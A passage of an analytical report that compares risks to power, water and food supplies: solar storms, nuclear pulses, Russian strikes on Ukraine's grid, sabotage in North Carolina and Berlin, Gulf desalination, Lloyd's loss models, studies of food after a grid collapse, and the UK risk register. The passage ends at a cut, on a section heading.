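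Tests of real transformers give this view some support. In a Finnish test published in 2002, engineers fed up to 200 amperes of direct current through the earth connection of a 400-kilovolt transformer. Some steel parts became very hot, but the transformer survived. Engineers have run few such tests, partly because a realistic one takes as much power as a small city uses. Transformers also differ in design, age and condition, so the survival of one is weak evidence about how an old transformer of another type would fare.

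The evidence from South Africa is more worrying. The engineers Trevor Gaunt and George Coetzee reported that eight large transformers there began to deteriorate right after the storms of late 2003 and failed months later. Currents too weak to trigger a relay may cause damage that owners never connect with a storm. Delayed failures would at least be spread out, giving utilities more time to find replacements. Manufacturers' engineers have disputed whether many of the failures blamed on storms were caused by them, and utilities and manufacturers hold much of the data that could settle the matter.

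*Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) simulates how heating affects transformers at more than 10,000 US substations. Eos reports that in the version published in 2026, a 100-year storm cuts power to 3.5 million people and a 250-year storm to up to 5 million. Both figures are far below Kappenman's 130 million. The researchers call their results a lower bound because the model leaves out voltage collapse and cascading failures. But the model also assumes that every site experiences its worst conditions at the same time, which raises the estimates.

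The model also does not estimate how long the power would stay off. It does not simulate repairs, and it counts a substation as failed whether its transformer burns out or a relay merely disconnects it. The correlation between its predictions and measurements from the May 2024 storm ranged from 0.02 at one monitoring site to 0.70 at another.

A Carrington-size storm seems most likely to cause a wide voltage collapse and damage a limited number of transformers. Restarting the grid could still take longer than the nine hours it took in Quebec if neighbouring grids were down too. Widespread destruction is harder to rule out for a storm stronger than any a modern grid has experienced.

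### What operators can do with a warning

Telescopes detect a solar eruption at once, which usually gives grid operators one to three days' notice. In that time they can cancel maintenance to keep every line available and start extra generators to support the voltage. But forecasters cannot reliably tell which way the magnetic field points in the cloud of erupted material until the cloud reaches spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, so early warnings are often false alarms.

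Grid operators get only a short final warning before a solar storm arrives. During a severe storm on 10 October 2026, the solar wind peaked at 904 kilometres a second, according to *Severe Geomagnetic Storm Hits Earth as Solar Wind Peaks at 904 km/s* (2026). At that speed, it covers the last 1.5 million kilometres to Earth in about 28 minutes. The 1859 cloud averaged roughly 2,300 kilometres a second on its way from the Sun, and at that speed operators would have about 11 minutes. They could reduce power flow on long lines and, in an emergency, disconnect customers or vulnerable equipment.

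Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) presents a machine-learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a solar storm arrives, where it is likely to cause damage. That would help operators protect particular transformers instead of cutting power across a whole region, though the fastest storms would probably leave them less time.

### The pulse from a nuclear explosion

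A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere also produces an electromagnetic pulse, which engineers divide into three parts. E1 lasts less than a millionth of a second and can damage electronics over a very wide area. E2 resembles the pulse from lightning, and ordinary surge protection stops much of it. E3 lasts from seconds to minutes and drives currents through long lines, much as a geomagnetic storm does. When the United States exploded a large weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962, some street lights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

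E1 makes a nuclear pulse worse than a solar storm of similar strength. It can damage the relays, communications and control computers that operators need to restart the grid, just as E3 is pulling the voltage down.

The EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2001, warned in 2008 that one such explosion could black out a large part of the country and that recovery could take months or years. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund, was less pessimistic. In 2017, it modelled the E3 from explosions over 11 places in the United States and found that each would put 3 to 14 large transformers at risk of overheating. In 2019, it concluded that E1 and E3 together could cause a blackout across several states but not a nationwide one. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities had protected their electronics against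 E1.

Many utilities have not done so, which makes EPRI's conclusion less reassuring. Former members of the commission also objected that EPRI had assumed too weak a pulse. The commission recommended a peak of 85 volts per kilometre for E3, well above the levels in EPRI's studies and more than three times the peak of about 25 that Oughton and colleagues calculated for a 100-year solar storm. Much of the data from nuclear tests is still secret, so outside engineers cannot easily check which figure is more realistic.

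## War, sabotage and blocked trade

Russian missiles and drones have done more damage to Ukraine's power grid than all known cyberattacks have done to grids worldwide. In August 2026, Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal said Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80% of the country's generating capacity since 2022, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*.

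### Ukraine's grid since October 2022

*The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) describes a new Russian campaign against Ukraine's energy system every autumn since October 2022. In the first winter, the strikes mostly hit the high-voltage network. Since March 2024, Russia has also attacked power stations on a large scale, and these take longer and cost more to restore, according to the energy think tank Green Deal Ukraina.

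Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity that operators could turn up on demand. It lost about 19 gigawatts of this in the first year of the war, according to the International Energy Agency, including plants that Russia occupied as well as those it damaged. Later losses are hard to add up because Russia hits plants again after crews repair them. A Ukrainian minister said in January 2026 that "this cycle keeps repeating" (UNITED24 Media, 2026).

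The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest of the war up to then. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Polish think tank OSW, estimates that Russia damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had available that autumn. Some power cuts lasted more than 24 hours. In Kyiv, around 6,000 of roughly 11,000 apartment blocks lost heating for several days at a time, which affected about two million people. Some homes cooled to 12°C. Caretakers had to drain the heating pipes, which often burst when hot water returned.

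The weather made the damage worse. On 31 January, during a very cold winter, cascading outages spread across seven Ukrainian regions and into Moldova on a grid that strikes had already weakened. OSW attributes the network failures of those months to both the cold and the strikes, and nobody can tell exactly how many hours of lost power each caused.

Ukraine got through the winter partly by importing about 20% of the electricity it consumed and partly by repairing damage quickly. By 5 March, crews had partly restored 3.5 of the 9 gigawatts, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026), and from the middle of the month households had some days without power cuts. Crews can usually repair drone damage within several hours to half a day, according to OSW. A plant destroyed by a ballistic missile takes far longer to rebuild.

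Russia's strikes on Ukraine's energy grid intensified again in autumn 2026. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 between September and late November (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026). In mid-November, almost 700,000 families across the country had no power, and repairs around Kyiv were taking four days (Mukhina, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, 2026). Power cuts in some regions reached 16 hours a day (LB.ua, 2026). By 4 December, most regions had rolling cuts scheduled around the clock, and the energy minister accused Russia of striking repair crews (Vivdych, *Fix it, get hit again*, 2026).

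DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, expects electricity shortages until the end of March 2027 even if Russia launches no major new strikes. It forecasts that unmet demand could reach 5.25 terawatt-hours, or 11% to 12% of the country's needs (Izvestia Ukraine, 2026). If all 31,500 megawatts that Spain and Portugal lost in the April 2025 blackout had stayed off for 17 hours, the shortfall would have been about 0.54 terawatt-hours, roughly a tenth as much.

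### Sabotage by small groups

A small attack can cut power for days. On the evening of 3 December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and more than 45,000 customers lost power. About 35,000 were still without it on the third day (WYSU, 2022), but nearly everyone had it back after four days (WFDD, *Power restored to North Carolina county affected by shooting*, 2022). Officials expected the repairs to cost millions of dollars. A woman died after the outage interrupted her oxygen treatment. Three years later, investigators had no new leads (George, *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later*, 2025).

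Arsonists cut power to about 45,000 households, or roughly 100,000 people, in south-west Berlin on 3 January 2026. OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) describes it as the city's longest power cut since 1945 and reports that it affected more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes. The local grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, reconnected about 7,000 households on the first night by changing other parts of the network. Its *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026) reports that about 24,700 households still had no power on 6 January, though all the care homes did by then. Crews finished a temporary repair the next day. DW (2026) reported that a far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe had claimed the attack online and that federal prosecutors had opened a terrorism investigation.

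The arson in Berlin probably did more harm to electricity customers than the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine. If the 24,700 households had been without power since the first night, their residents alone had lost about 3.3 million person-hours of electricity by midday on 6 January. In Ukraine, some 230,000 people were without power for up to six hours, or about 1.4 million person-hours at most. But neither the Berlin outage nor the one in North Carolina spread into a wider blackout, and a group would have had to send people to ten cities to repeat the attack in all of them.

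### Water supplies in two wars

Strikes on Ukraine's grid also cut off water. A woman whose mother lives in a Kyiv apartment block told ABC News that when the power goes out, so do the heat, gas and water. These interruptions usually last hours. Damage to the water supply itself has lasted much longer. Fighting in April 2022 wrecked the pipeline that carried river water to Mykolaiv, and for more than three years residents could not drink their tap water. In June 2023, the destruction of the Russian-held Kakhovka dam drained a reservoir that much of southern Ukraine relied on. The UN estimated that 700,000 people needed drinking water.

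The Gulf states have few rivers and depend heavily on desalinated seawater. It provides about 90% of the drinking water in Kuwait, 86% in Oman and 70% in Saudi Arabia, according to Fortune (2026). The smaller states of Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait have a water reserve of "a few days to a week", according to Low, a University of Utah scholar quoted in Scientific American's *War in Iran spotlights the risk to drinking water for millions*.

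The war that began on 28 February 2026 put the Gulf's desalination plants within range of missiles and drones, but the confirmed harm is much smaller than the region's dependence on them might suggest. In the first days, reports described damage at power and water plants in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, but both kept running (CSIS, *Could Iran Disrupt the Gulf Countries’ Desalinated Water Supplies?*). On 7 March, Iran accused the United States of attacking a plant on Qeshm Island and cutting off water to 30 villages. The next day, Bahrain said that Iranian drones had damaged one of its 103 plants, according to Think Global Health. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that the United States denied the Qeshm attack and that Bahrain lost no supply.

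Kuwait was hit harder in July. KLKN-TV's *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant* describes a direct strike, whereas earlier damage in the war came from falling debris. In July, Fortune (2026) reported two attacks on Kuwaiti desalination plants in two days.

A country with 103 desalination plants can lose one and keep most of its water supply, unless that plant is among the largest. Keeping many plants running would be harder during a long campaign of attacks, or after an oil spill that clogged their intakes. The war has already caused oil slicks in the Gulf that are visible from space.

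Who attacked which plant may stay in dispute for some time. Gleick (2026), in *Desalination, water, and war*, argues that the attacks reported in March would violate international law if confirmed. Each government therefore has a reason to deny its own attacks and publicise the other's.

### Grain, fuel and fertiliser

Russia's invasion closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports in February 2022 and trapped more than 20 million tonnes of grain. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) index of world food prices rose almost 13% in a month to a record in March. The blockade caused only part of this rise, since prices had been climbing before the war and energy was expensive. Prices began to fall before the first grain ships left in August under an agreement brokered by the UN and Turkey. Ships carried nearly 33 million tonnes under the agreement before Russia withdrew in July 2023.

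The 2026 war has mainly blocked supplies that farmers need to grow food, such as fuel and fertiliser. In June, the FAO's chief economist said tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen by more than 95% (Clarksen, 2026, *FAO warns Hormuz closure has become a critical failure point*). Fuel prices rose first. OSW found that diesel at Ukrainian filling stations rose 35% between the start of March and 25 March, and that the price of imported natural gas rose by about half. Fertiliser prices rose next, with export prices for urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, up about 40% by early April, according to Predictive History Analysis, a website that summarised a UN report. The strait normally carries about 30% of the world's urea exports, according to S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz closure may trigger ‘severe’ food price crisis* (2026), though Al Jazeera's *World faces food ‘catastrophe’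 if Strait of Hormuz disruption persists* puts the share at nearly half.

Food prices moved much less in the first months. The FAO's index rose 1.6% in April, and this spring it was still about 21% below its March 2022 peak, according to FreshFruitPortal's *FAO warns of severe global food security risks*. The FAO's chief economist said in April that the last good harvest had kept bread and wheat from becoming more expensive.

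A fertiliser shortage affects food supplies only at harvest, so the effect on food comes months after the effect on fuel. In May 2026, the FAO warned of a severe food price crisis within six to 12 months. It also expected cereal farmers to lose up to 5% of their income in 2026, according to CFR, an American think tank. These are forecasts, and a good harvest elsewhere could make the outcome less severe. The poorest importers are least able to adjust. The UN trade agency UNCTAD names Sudan, Tanzania and Somalia among the countries that depend heavily on Gulf fertiliser.

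No known cyberattack on a food company has visibly moved world prices. The attack on United Natural Foods emptied some American shelves, but other distributors were still delivering. A closed strait affects every buyer of the same commodity at once, and farmers cannot quickly find another source for millions of tonnes.

### Physical and digital attack compared

| | Physical attack | Cyberattack |
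|---|---|---|
| Reach | Missiles need to be in range, and saboteurs have to travel to each site | Any connected system, and sometimes hundreds of sites in a night |
| Cost | Very high for a missile campaign, low for a few saboteurs | Mostly skilled staff and time, and very little against unprotected devices |
| Repair time | Hours to days for network damage, often months or longer for a power station | Usually hours to days, longer if equipment breaks |
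| Deniability | Little for missiles, more for saboteurs | Considerable at first, though investigators often name a suspect later |
| Repeatability | Attackers can hit a repaired site again while their weapons last | The victim can close the way in, but the same weakness may exist elsewhere |

Physical campaigns use a great deal of weaponry. In the first eight weeks of 2026, Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the facilities of Ukraine's grid operator alone, according to OSW. bne IntelliNews cites estimates that Ukraine spends $1 billion a month on drone attacks against Russian targets. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a cyberattack on a grid, but a team of hackers must cost far less.

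Russia can fire missiles again at a plant that engineers have just repaired, whereas hackers usually lose their access once the victim discovers the intrusion. Hackers can still attack other victims with the same flaw, as the second wave of freezer attacks in November showed.

A government that can destroy a power station may seem to have little reason to hack one, and the war in Ukraine strongly supports this view. The Ukrainian government counted nearly 6,000 Russian attacks on its energy system between the start of the invasion and late February 2026, and more than 1,000 further strikes followed that autumn. Only one outage during the invasion has been publicly confirmed as the work of hackers, and it happened on a day when Russia was also firing missiles. A cyberattack that opened breakers across Kyiv would leave the city's power stations intact, and the outage would probably end within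 a day.

Digital attacks are evidently useful to states where open bombing would be impossible or too dangerous. Russia has not fired missiles at Polish power plants, which would risk a war with NATO, whereas the December 2025 cyberattack on Poland brought sanctions more than six months later. Iran used missiles and drones against neighbours within range, and France blames an Iranian unit for sabotaging refrigerators some 4,000 kilometres away.

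The attacks may have stayed below the threshold of war partly because they did so little harm. If hackers cut off a NATO country's power for a week in winter and people died, its government would be under heavy pressure to retaliate, even if nothing had exploded. The attacks that are easiest to get away with are therefore those that matter least to the victim, and a state that became much better at causing damage might have less freedom to use that ability.

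A state that wants to deny responsibility could use paid saboteurs instead of hackers. The Berlin arson suggests that a small group can cause a longer outage than any known cyberattack has. But saboteurs have to appear in person and may be arrested, and they could not have reached 700 French businesses overnight.

Cyberattacks can also help a military operation without causing lasting damage. According to unnamed US officials, hackers cut power to most of Caracas for a few minutes while troops seized Maduro. Such a short outage may greatly help a raid, but it would be almost useless to a government trying to freeze a city into surrender. During a bombardment, hackers could do more by slowing repairs, for example by disrupting the systems used to dispatch crews. In December, hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor, but that kind of attack does not stop crews from repairing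 lines.

AI would probably change cyberattacks more than physical attacks. It could give a government with few skilled hackers a cheap way to attack distant countries, and help a government with many gain access to more sites before a war. But to cause months of shortages, as missiles have in Ukraine, AI would have to help attackers break large equipment or keep shutting it down faster than engineers could restart it.

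## Loss estimates that put the hazards side by side

Hurricane Maria left Puerto Rico's electricity customers without power for at least 2,000 times as many total hours as the 2015 cyberattack did Ukraine's. Insurers and researchers have to use models to estimate losses from disasters that have never happened, such as a worldwide loss of electricity, and the results depend heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure.

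### Six power cuts in customer-hours

The totals below are rough calculations from published customer counts and restoration times. Where officials counted people instead of customers, the calculation assumes 2.5 people per customer account.

| Event | Main cause | Customers × hours without power | Customer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | 225,000 × 1 to 6 | 0.2 to 1.4 million |
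| Berlin, 2026 | Arson | 45,000 × 12 to 96, in stages | 2.8 to 3.4 million |
| Quebec, 1989 | Solar storm | 2.4 million × 5 to 12 | 12 to 29 million |
| Texas, 2021 | Extreme cold | 4.5 to 8.3 million × 42 | 190 to 350 million |
| North America, 2003 | Trees, failed alarms and operators' mistakes | 20 million × 12 to 48 | 240 to 960 million |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | 1.5 million × 2,000 to 2,400 | 3.0 to 3.6 billion |

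The Berlin figure is the best documented. About 24,700 households lost power for roughly four days (2.4 million customer-hours) and 7,000 for about half a day (0.1 million). The other 13,300 got power back at some point in between, which adds 0.3 to 1 million.

The other durations are less certain. Most of Quebec had power again after nine hours, though *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, gives 12 hours. The average outage would be nearer five hours if service returned steadily. In Texas, a University of Houston survey found that people who lost power went without it for 42 hours on average. It also found that 69% of respondents lost power, which implies about 8.3 million accounts, well above the official count of 4.5 million. The 2003 average is a guess, because many customers had power by the next morning, while New York City took about 29 hours and some places took four days.

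A Harvard-led survey found that households in Puerto Rico had averaged 84 days without electricity by the end of 2017, when many still had no power. The Rhodium Group, a US research firm, put the total outage at 3.4 billion customer-hours by April 2018. Despite the wide ranges, only Texas and the 2003 blackout could plausibly swap places in the ranking.

The table compares famous events, so it can't show how often each kind happens. It also leaves out war. One day of power cuts on the scale of Ukraine's in mid-November 2026 would total 17 million customer-hours, at least 12 times the total for the 2015 cyberattack. The sabotage of refrigerators at 700 French businesses would count as zero customer-hours, because the businesses kept their electricity.

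### How Lloyd's prices a disaster

The London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university research group, have used broadly similar methods to estimate the cost of several kinds of disaster. In the first scenario, extreme weather ruins harvests in major farming regions and causes food and water shortages (Lloyd's, 2023). Later, separate scenarios cover a cyberattack that disables a major payments system, a superpower's invasion of a large economy, and a solar storm that damages grids and satellites. The war scenario includes the closure of major trade routes, and more than 80% of the world's imports and exports travel by sea, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

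The modellers start with the output they expect the world economy to produce over five years without the disaster. They define three versions of the event, from "major" to "extreme", and judge how badly each would affect particular cities and countries and how quickly output would recover. The loss is the total shortfall over the five years. For example, if expected output were $100 trillion a year, and a disaster reduced it by 2% in the first year and 1% in the second before a full recovery, the loss would be $3 trillion.

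Lloyd's averages the losses from the three versions, giving more weight to the likelier ones. It then multiplies that average by the probability of the event to get an expected loss. Dividing the expected loss by the average loss therefore gives the probability Lloyd's used.

| Scenario | Average five-year loss | Mildest to worst version | Expected loss | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
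| Geopolitical conflict | $14.5 trillion | $7.8 to $50 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 9.7% |
| Food and water shock | $5.0 trillion | $3.0 to $18 trillion | $710 billion | 14% |
| Cyberattack on payments | $3.5 trillion | $2.3 to $16 trillion | $140 billion | 4% |
| Solar storm | $2.4 trillion | $1.2 to $9.1 trillion | $17 billion | 0.7% |

Multiplying by probability keeps the hazards in the same order but greatly widens the gaps between them. The average loss from a conflict is six times that from a solar storm, but the expected loss is about 82 times as large. Lloyd's estimates that a volcanic eruption, in the same series, would rank below all four, with an average loss of $1.6 trillion and an expected loss of $14 billion.

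The cyberattack estimate in the table covers how much hackers could cost the economy by stopping people from paying for things. Such an attack would not directly interrupt power, water or food, so the estimate does not measure what would happen if hackers shut those systems down.

### Problems with the probabilities

The expected losses don't all seem to cover the same length of time. For the payments attack, Lloyd's puts the odds of the mildest version at 1 in 30 years and of the worst at 1 in 1,000 years. Together, those odds come to about 3.4% a year, so a total of 4% leaves a plausible 0.6% for the middle version.

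The probabilities for the food and water shock do not add up in the same way. *The economic impact*, from Lloyd's, gives the mildest version a 1 in 50 chance each year and the worst a 1 in 1,000 chance, for a total of 2.1%. Even if the middle version were as likely as the mildest, the total would be only 4.1%, far below the implied 14%. But a 3% chance each year comes to 14% over five years. If Lloyd's calculated it that way, the expected loss for a single year is about $150 billion, almost the same as for the payments attack.

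The 9.7% probability of conflict may also cover five years. If it were annual, there would be a superpower war about once a decade, which doesn't fit the period since 1947 that Lloyd's used for its odds. Spread over five years, it would be about 2% a year, and the expected loss would fall to roughly $290 billion. Conflict would still come first, but the food shock and the payments attack would be too close to rank.

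Few if any wars since 1947 have matched this scenario, so even a careful count gives a very uncertain rate. Lloyd's acknowledges that cyberattacks also have few precedents. It says payment companies mostly run different software from one another, and that an attack would need to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the whole system. That is hard to reconcile with expecting a $2.3 trillion attack once every 30 years.

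The solar storm estimate seems too high. *Extreme space weather*, from Lloyd's, matches its mildest scenario to the 1989 storm and describes less than a week of disruption, but puts the loss at $1.2 trillion. The 1989 storm did hundreds of millions of dollars of damage, mostly in Quebec. Today's economy is larger and relies more on satellites, but those changes don't seem enough to explain a thousandfold increase.

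Lloyd's probability for a solar storm, on the other hand, looks too low. Love estimates a 23% chance per decade of a storm stronger than the one in 1989, or about 2.6% a year, whereas Lloyd's implies 0.7% a year for all three versions combined. Correcting only one of these errors could make the expected loss less accurate, because one error raises it and the other lowers it.

### What the models count, and who pays for them

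Losses that spread from one business to another are easy to count twice. If a factory loses both its electricity and its main supplier, a model that adds the two effects together would count the same lost output twice. Adding losses across the scenarios would cause a similar error, since a war between superpowers would probably include cyberattacks and food shortages.

Other choices make the loss estimates too low. Lloyd's counts only the first five years of losses, although it expects the food shock to leave the world economy permanently smaller than it would otherwise have been. Economic output is also a poor measure of human harm, because hunger in a poor country may barely affect world output.

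The scenarios are not fully comparable either. For the payments attack, the solar storm and the conflict, the modellers added up losses across the world. For the food shock, they assumed it began in the United States and affected other countries less, depending on their trade and their ability to manage without imports. They also modelled food shocks centred on other regions, and estimated a loss of $4.6 trillion for one centred on Greater China.

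Lloyd's has a commercial interest in large estimates, and it recommends buying insurance in several of the scenarios. Carrier Management (2023) put cyber insurance premiums at around $9.2 billion in 2022, so the market had a lot of room to grow. But insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have some reason to model it carefully. These public scenarios do not replace the disaster tests that Lloyd's requires of its insurers.

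### The "Business Blackout" of 2015

Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers had already modelled an attack on a power grid in *Business Blackout*, published in July 2015. In its scenario, hackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without electricity. The estimated cost to the US economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. *Business Blackout* describes the attack as improbable but technologically possible.

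No publicly known cyberattack, including the one in Ukraine five months later, has come close to this scenario. The scenario also predates current AI models, so it is mainly useful for showing what insurers feared at the time.

### Food without electricity for a year or more

If electricity failed worldwide for years, farms would gradually lose fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and pumped water. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what this would do to maize, rice, soya beans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. The paper lists nuclear pulses, solar storms, pandemics and coordinated cyberattacks as possible causes of such a failure, but its model starts after the grid has failed.

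The researchers divided the world's cropland into small squares and compared yields with the inputs farmers used there, allowing for climate and soil. They fitted a formula of this kind for each crop:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input or a growing condition, and the matching β measures its effect. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing one input cut the yield by 20% and losing another cut it by 30%, the farm would keep 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of its harvest.

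Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that in the first year farmers would have no electric irrigation but could still run their machines on stored diesel. Leftover fertiliser would cover about 12% of normal use. From the second year, these stocks would be gone, and farmers would rely on draft cattle for labour and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
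| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Heavily industrialised regions such as Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while Africa could lose about 26% on average. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions might cope with global catastrophes, predicts that places using few inputs would keep roughly their current production. But Moersdorf and colleagues' model is least reliable where yields are already low, so the advantage of low-input places is uncertain.

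The true losses could easily be worse. The model leaves out seed supplies and farmers' lack of practice with older methods, and it assumes that somebody can make and distribute enough hand tools. Diesel might also run short sooner, because the estimated world stock is only about a third more than farms use in a year, and most lorries and emergency generators need it too. The model also produced at least one implausible result, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. This may come from poor data or from comparing places that differ in ways the model doesn't account for.

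An earlier study, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), was more pessimistic about yields but much more optimistic about survival. It put preindustrial yields about 60% below today's, but noted that farmers now understand fertiliser and pests much better than preindustrial farmers did. It concluded that methods not dependent on industry could feed everyone several times over.

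People could also eat crops that now go to animals. Livestock consume 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take another 9%, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites an estimate that using all crops as human food would make about 70% more calories available. If yields fell by 45%, eating all crops directly would still provide about 94% of today's supply (0.55 × 1.7). This calculation is optimistic, because draft animals would need some feed and the food would still have to reach people. Existing stocks would last only around six months.

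### Food imports and the length of the outage

Many countries depend on imported crops. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, used Moersdorf and colleagues' yields for later years in a model of world trade and found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their staple crop imports. Losses would be 50% to 100% after a nuclear war that put enough soot into the air to block sunlight.

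Their model reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. A real government would probably feed its own people first. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest fell by 30%, its exports would fall to 21 tonnes in the model, but to zero if its people ate as much as before. The researchers also left out wider economic effects, so imports could fall much more than they estimate.

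The length of the outage matters as much as its size. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) simulated how losing electricity would affect fuel, the internet, transport and workers, and through them the US food supply. If the grid recovered from a severe cyberattack within weeks or months, people would eat much less, but the food would probably still provide enough calories for everyone if shared fairly. A year-long recovery from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse could lead to widespread famine.

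The difference between the estimates for a cyberattack and a nuclear pulse depends largely on how long the researchers assumed repairs would take, so it does not show that a cyberattack is inherently less dangerous. Blouin and colleagues checked their model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, but those lasted days and are weak evidence about a year without power.

David Denkenberger co-wrote all five of these studies of food after a catastrophe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. He also co-founded ALLFED, a non-profit that promotes preparation for such disasters. The group does not always choose the most alarming interpretation, though. Its *Catastrophic risks to food* says a storm like the one in 1859 is unlikely to directly cause a global loss of infrastructure, and that the likelihood of the various causes is unclear.

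Bad weather is much more likely than a global blackout to cause a large food shock. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimated 80% chance that harvests will fail in several major farming regions at once this century and reduce world yields by at least 10%. Adding the other catastrophes raises the total above 90%, but they stress that these numbers are highly uncertain.

### Adding AI to the estimates

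Neither the Lloyd's scenarios nor these food studies calculate how AI would change the losses. García Martínez and colleagues name AI as a possible risk factor but don't quantify its effect. Murray and colleagues model AI-assisted hacking but don't compare it with storms and wars. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines how an AI-related disruption could spread between connected systems, and points out that it would spread only if backups and emergency crews also failed.

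AI could make a severe attack more likely, longer or both. As a rough calculation, suppose an attack left the 93 million people in *Business Blackout* without power for an average of three days. At 2.5 people per customer account, they would lose about 2.7 billion customer-hours of power. Ordinary American power cuts total just under 1 billion customer-hours a year, or about six hours for each of some 160 million customers.

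If such an attack happened once in 200 years, it would add an average of 13 million customer-hours of lost power a year, or 1.4% of the ordinary total. If AI made it ten times as likely, it would add 14%. If AI also helped the attackers keep the power off for three weeks instead of three days, the average yearly loss would be about as large as that from all ordinary power cuts combined.

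## How governments, grid bodies and experts rank the risks

The British government rates the loss of drinking water and a pandemic as the two most severe risks facing the country, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity. The government rates a cyberattack on a water company two steps lower for impact. Officials use ratings like these to help decide which emergencies get plans and money.

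### How a risk register works

A national risk register is a government's published list of the emergencies it prepares for. The UK's is the public version of a classified assessment, and the edition of 14 July 2026 contains 95 risks. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case, the most severe version that is still plausible. They estimate the chance that this version will happen at least once and score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) lists seven kinds of impact, including harm to people, economic damage and loss of essential services, and the score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. A chart called a risk matrix plots impact against likelihood.

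The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) also divides likelihood into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. Officials use data and models to estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability, and look only two years ahead because such threats change faster.

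Putting both kinds of risk on one chart makes attacks look less likely than they are, because attacks are assessed over two years and the other risks over five. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, but a 10% chance over two years is about 5.1% a year, or 23% over five years if the threat stayed constant.

| Risk in the 2026 register | Impact | Chance of the reasonable worst case | Period |
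|---|---|---|---|
| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | Catastrophic | 5% to 25% | 5 years |
| National power failure | Catastrophic | "Low" (1% to 5% in an earlier edition) | 5 years |
| Severe space weather | Significant | 5% to 25% | 5 years |
| Physical attack on infrastructure | Significant | 1% to 5% | 2 years |
| Cyberattack, including on water | Moderate | 5% to 25% | 2 years |
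| Food contamination | Probably moderate | Probably 5% to 25% | 5 years |
| Food shortage | No entry of its own | – | – |

The earlier figure for power failure comes from The Record, which also noted that a cyberattack could be the cause. The guide's chart identifies risks by number rather than name, but one is probably food contamination, based on the order of risks in the 2025 edition. The rating for space weather is equivalent to a 10% to 44% chance per decade, which fits another storm like Quebec's in 1989 better than it fits most estimates for a second Carrington storm.

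The government raised the impact of water loss to catastrophic this year after finding that it would disrupt other essential services much more than expected. The cyberattack on water is a new entry, in which destructive software leaves a water company unable to see or control its equipment and recovery takes several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact can mean up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. No known attack on a water utility has done nearly that much harm.

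The two water entries overlap, since hacking is one possible cause of the wider failure. An entry that covers every cause will rank at least as high as one that covers a single cause. Splitting a risk can also lower its rating. A disaster with a 12% chance falls in the 5% to 25% band, but if officials list four equally likely causes separately, each has a chance of about 3% and falls in the band below.

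Averaging can also hide a severe scenario. The 2025 edition charted physical attacks on infrastructure as a single point, which was the average of several scenarios. Two scenarios that scored 5 and 1 for impact would appear as a 3.

Food shortages appear in the register only as a consequence of other disasters, such as a national power failure. The environment department, Defra, judged that a full emergency plan for food would cost too much for the level of risk and is writing a more basic one. The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) criticises Defra for deciding this without explicitly assessing how much risk it would accept. Defra had also judged that no single food site was critical enough to include in the government's database of critical infrastructure. Even if that is true of each site, the French refrigerator attacks showed that hundreds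 of unimportant sites can fail in one night.

### Switzerland and the United States

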